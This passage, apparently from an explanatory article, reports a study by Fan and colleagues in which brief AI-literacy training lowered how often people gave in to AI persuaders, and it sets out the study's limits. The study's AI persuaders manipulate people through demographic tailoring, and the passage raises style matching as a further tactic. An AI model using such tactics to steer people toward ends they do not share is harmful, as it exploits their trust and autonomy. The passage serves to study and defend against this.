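If 50 in 100 people would have given in without the exercise, 42% lower odds mean that about 37 would do so after it, which is about 26% fewer people rather than 42% fewer. The true effect could be much smaller, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds. No real money was at stake, although participants were told to act as if it were, and nobody checked whether the protection lasted beyond the session.

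The training also made people less likely to do what the charity asked. Fan and colleagues see this as a possible drawback, because AI can persuade people to do things that are good for them, such as exercising. There were hints that trained people could tell the charity from the persuader with no cause. Among people who gave anything, trained people gave more to the charity than untrained people did ($72 compared with $63) and less to the persuader with no cause ($43 compared with $61), but these groups were small.

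It is unclear how the exercise worked. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those ratings did not predict who gave in. Trained people even rated the hotel assistant as more persuasive than untrained people did. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports protection in politics too, so the benefit may not be limited to shopping and donations. Neither result shows whether training would help against style matching. The persuaders that Fan and colleagues built adapted to people's demographics, not their writing, and someone who has learned to spot an emotional appeal may still not notice that a text matches their own style.
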